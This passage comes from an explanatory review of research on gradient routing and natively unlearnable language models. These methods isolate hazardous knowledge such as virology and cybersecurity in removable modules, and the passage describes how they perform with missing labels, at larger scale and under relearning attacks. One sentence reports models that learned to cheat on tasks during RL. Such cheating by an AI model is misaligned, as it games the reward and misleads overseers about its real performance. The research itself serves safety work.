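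The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language used as a proxy for specialised code. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text. The general text included scientific papers in the same format, so that a module couldn't appear useful just by learning that format.

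GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. A single training run replaced five filtered models, one for general text alone and one for each subject. When the researchers switched on all four modules at once, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, though they had never trained it with all four on. Each module can be switched on or off separately, so there are 16 possible versions of the model.

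LoRA did about equally well when the developer wanted at most one restricted subject at a time, but combining its add-ons made the model worse. With accurate labels, then, a developer can put knowledge into a removable part without gradient routing, by leaving the subject out of pretraining and teaching it to an add-on afterwards.

### Missing labels and larger models

The methods differed more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights and left half of the training data unlabelled. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module active. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

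This is the best evidence for absorption in realistic text. But the researchers removed labels regardless of content, so the labelled half was a fair sample of each subject. If a real classifier missed a whole speciality, absorption could still help if that speciality resembled the labelled text, much as "Oregon" followed "California". Nobody seems to have tested this with hazardous subjects, and Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question.

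GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Here the researchers kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as models grew, because the ordinary models gained more from the restricted text. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. GRAM's virology result at 5 billion weights was also unexpectedly high, which they attribute to a change in how they combined updates from different batches.

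Larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, but this is partly a result of the test. Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens from each removed subject. That was over a fifth of the subject's original training text for the smallest models, but only about 0.2% for the largest. They describe the test as simulating an attacker with limited resources, and expect that more data or compute would recover part of the knowledge, as it does with filtered models. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they didn't measure how much text would restore the knowledge completely.

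In larger models, researchers have so far used gradient routing to remove behaviour rather than knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it to remove a tendency to cheat on tasks from models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. Anthropic collaborated on GRAM but has not applied it to any Claude model, and says it may never do so.

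### Removing a single article

A developer may want to remove one document instead of a whole subject. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of removable units. Each layer had 500 shared units that were always active and 8,000 removable units, of which each article used 100.

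Unlike SGTM, this method lets every article change the shared units. Ghosal and colleagues argue that facts found in only one article still end up in that article's own removable units. Updates from other articles interfere with the fact in the shared units, so the removable units learn it first. This leaves little of the fact for the shared units to learn, much as in absorption.

Switching off an article's units removed most of the facts that appeared only there. Facts that also appeared in other articles survived, as did some that the model could infer. A model retrained without the article showed the same pattern. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

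If the knowledge is hazardous, it would be a drawback that facts shared between sources survive. The developer could instead treat all the text on a subject as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. With the units for those books switched off, their model relearned the books about as slowly as a model never trained on them. But this approach again requires someone to decide which documents belong to the subject, and they must do so before training.

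### Separable by design

None of these experiments shows where an ordinary model stores knowledge, because the researchers chose the location themselves. Shilov and colleagues chose the units for biology before the model had learned anything, and a different set would presumably have worked as well. Boglioni and colleagues placed facts in weights they had picked at random.

The experiments show that a network can work well with much of its specialised knowledge in a small part of its weights. If ordinary models spread virology widely over their weights, this is probably because nothing in training discourages it, not because they have to store it that way.

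There are limits to how far training can separate a subject from the rest. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the restricted topics could update the general weights. The compute ratio was 0.88 on the topics they kept and 0.69 on those they removed when it never could, compared with 1.04 and 0.89 when it always could. These updates helped the model learn the restricted topics, but also left more of that knowledge behind after removal. The best setting depends on how much the subject has in common with other subjects. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one capability may unavoidably harm another that depends on the same knowledge.

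All the results on hazardous subjects also rely on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, and Roland and colleagues measured only loss. The difference between predicting text and performing a task matters most for cybersecurity. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while almost all ordinary computer code went into the general training text. Switching off the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but it is unknown whether this would also make a model worse at finding a flaw in a program.
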